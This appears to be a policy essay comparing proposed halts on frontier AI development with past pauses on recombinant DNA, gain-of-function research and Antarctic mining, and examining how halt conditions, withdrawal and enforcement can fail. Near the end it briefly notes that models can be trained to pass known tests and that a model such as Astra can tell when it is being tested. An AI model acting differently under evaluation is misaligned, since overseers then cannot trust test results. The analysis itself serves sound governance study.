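In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues worldwide to voluntarily postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new organisms spreading. Biologists could therefore resume work behind good barriers before they knew how dangerous it was, and they did so after the Asilomar conference of February 1975. The participants matched the strictness of the precautions to the apparent risk of each experiment. As Scher and colleagues note, their guidelines still prohibited especially dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic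 organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official rules in 1976.

The scientists who judged the danger were largely the people who wanted to do the experiments, and the public had little say at first. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT put on hold while a review board of local citizens studied them. The board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. This is a rare example of something like the "public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. It worked because the council knew which public it was asking, gave a particular group the job and could act on their answer, whereas the statement's signatories have settled none of these things.

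The condition for ending the American pause on gain-of-function research was institutional. The government had to adopt a new policy, after advice from a biosecurity board and the National Academies. Such research can make a virus more dangerous, usually to learn how it might change in nature. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for reviewing proposals.

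Officials judged that the condition had been met, which was strictly true because a policy now existed. Nobody had to find that the research was safe. In 2023 the same biosecurity board concluded that the policy's definition of dangerous research was too narrow, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension until officials had written a stricter policy. Sanders and Casar's pause could also end with inadequate rules, because it requires rules to exist but not to be good.

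The Antarctic mining ban comes closest to a permanent prohibition. The Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991 and in force since 1998, prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The countries with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can call a review conference. Lifting the ban there would require a majority that included three-quarters of the countries that had voting rights when the protocol was adopted, as well as binding rules for deciding whether and how mining could go ahead. If an adopted change had not taken effect within three years, a country could give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

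The protocol therefore bans mining indefinitely but provides a difficult, definite way to reopen the question. Governments decide, and they don't have to find that mining would be harmless. MIRI's draft also has no end date and requires agreement among the governments in charge. Stop AI's proposal has no comparable way to reopen the question.

But Antarctica was a much easier case. No company was making money from mines there when governments banned them, and a mine is difficult to hide. The leading AI companies already have billions of dollars in revenue and would lobby from the first day of a halt to end it. The biological precedents are closer to AI in that the researchers wanted to continue and expected to learn something useful. But those halts covered only a small part of the field, and most biologists could continue with other work. A halt on training more capable models would affect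 the main business of several large companies.

### When nobody can meet the condition

A condition can be so demanding that a temporary halt becomes permanent. PauseAI discusses this risk in connection with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that people might one day worry so much about AI that all AI development becomes taboo or illegal. Humanity would then lose AI's benefits and might face other existential dangers that AI could have helped prevent. PauseAI responds by stating that development should resume when people can build provably safe AI, though stating the condition clearly doesn't make it achievable.

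A halt that never ends isn't a failure if safety is impossible, but it is one if researchers find a method that is safe enough by any reasonable standard and can't meet the conditions as written. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure of 0.002 per cent a year could lead to this, because a system might be that safe even if no one could measure it. A "broad scientific consensus" might also never be reached if a determined minority refused to accept any evidence.

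An impossible condition also misleads supporters who expect the halt to end. They will eventually notice that it can't, and may feel that they agreed to a ban presented as a temporary halt. Regular reviews would help if the reviewers could change the condition as well as check whether anyone had met it. MIRI's Executive Council could do this at any time by amending the treaty. But governments tired of waiting might lower the standard for political reasons.

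### When officials end a halt under pressure

The opposite failure is to declare that a condition has been met when it hasn't. Officials might do this because an election is close, companies threaten to move abroad, or they believe a rival is cheating. In the last case, Scher and colleagues write, world leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of cancelling the treaty and building it themselves. A government in that position would want to believe any alignment researcher who said the problem was solved.

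MIRI's consensus requirement offers some protection, because Washington and Beijing can each refuse if the other is impatient. It offers much less if both fear the same third country. It also can't keep a government in the treaty. The draft would have unlimited duration, but a member could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

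Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons programme, and sanctions did not stop it. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A government that lost its chips on leaving would gain little by pretending that alignment was solved. But few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off their data centres, and a malfunction or a false accusation could start a serious conflict.

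Vague conditions are easier to declare met than precise ones. A president could find a dozen scientists and call them a consensus, but would find it harder to claim that a system had passed a test it had publicly failed. Precise conditions have a different weakness, because companies can train a model to pass a known test, and a model such as Astra can often tell when it is being tested. Voluntary pauses have the weakest protection, because each company judges its own safeguards while its competitors carry on.

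Lifting a halt in stages can reduce both dangers. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA from the late 1970s onwards, as experiments went ahead without the accidents people had feared. Nobody had to prove in 1975 that the whole field was safe, and officials who relaxed a rule too early could have tightened it again. A government could raise an AI compute limit gradually in the same way, studying each new generation of models. This would work if dangerous behaviour appeared first in systems that people could still switch off. If MIRI is right that the worst problems appear only in systems that people can't recover from, the early stages would go well and officials would have no warning before the final stage.
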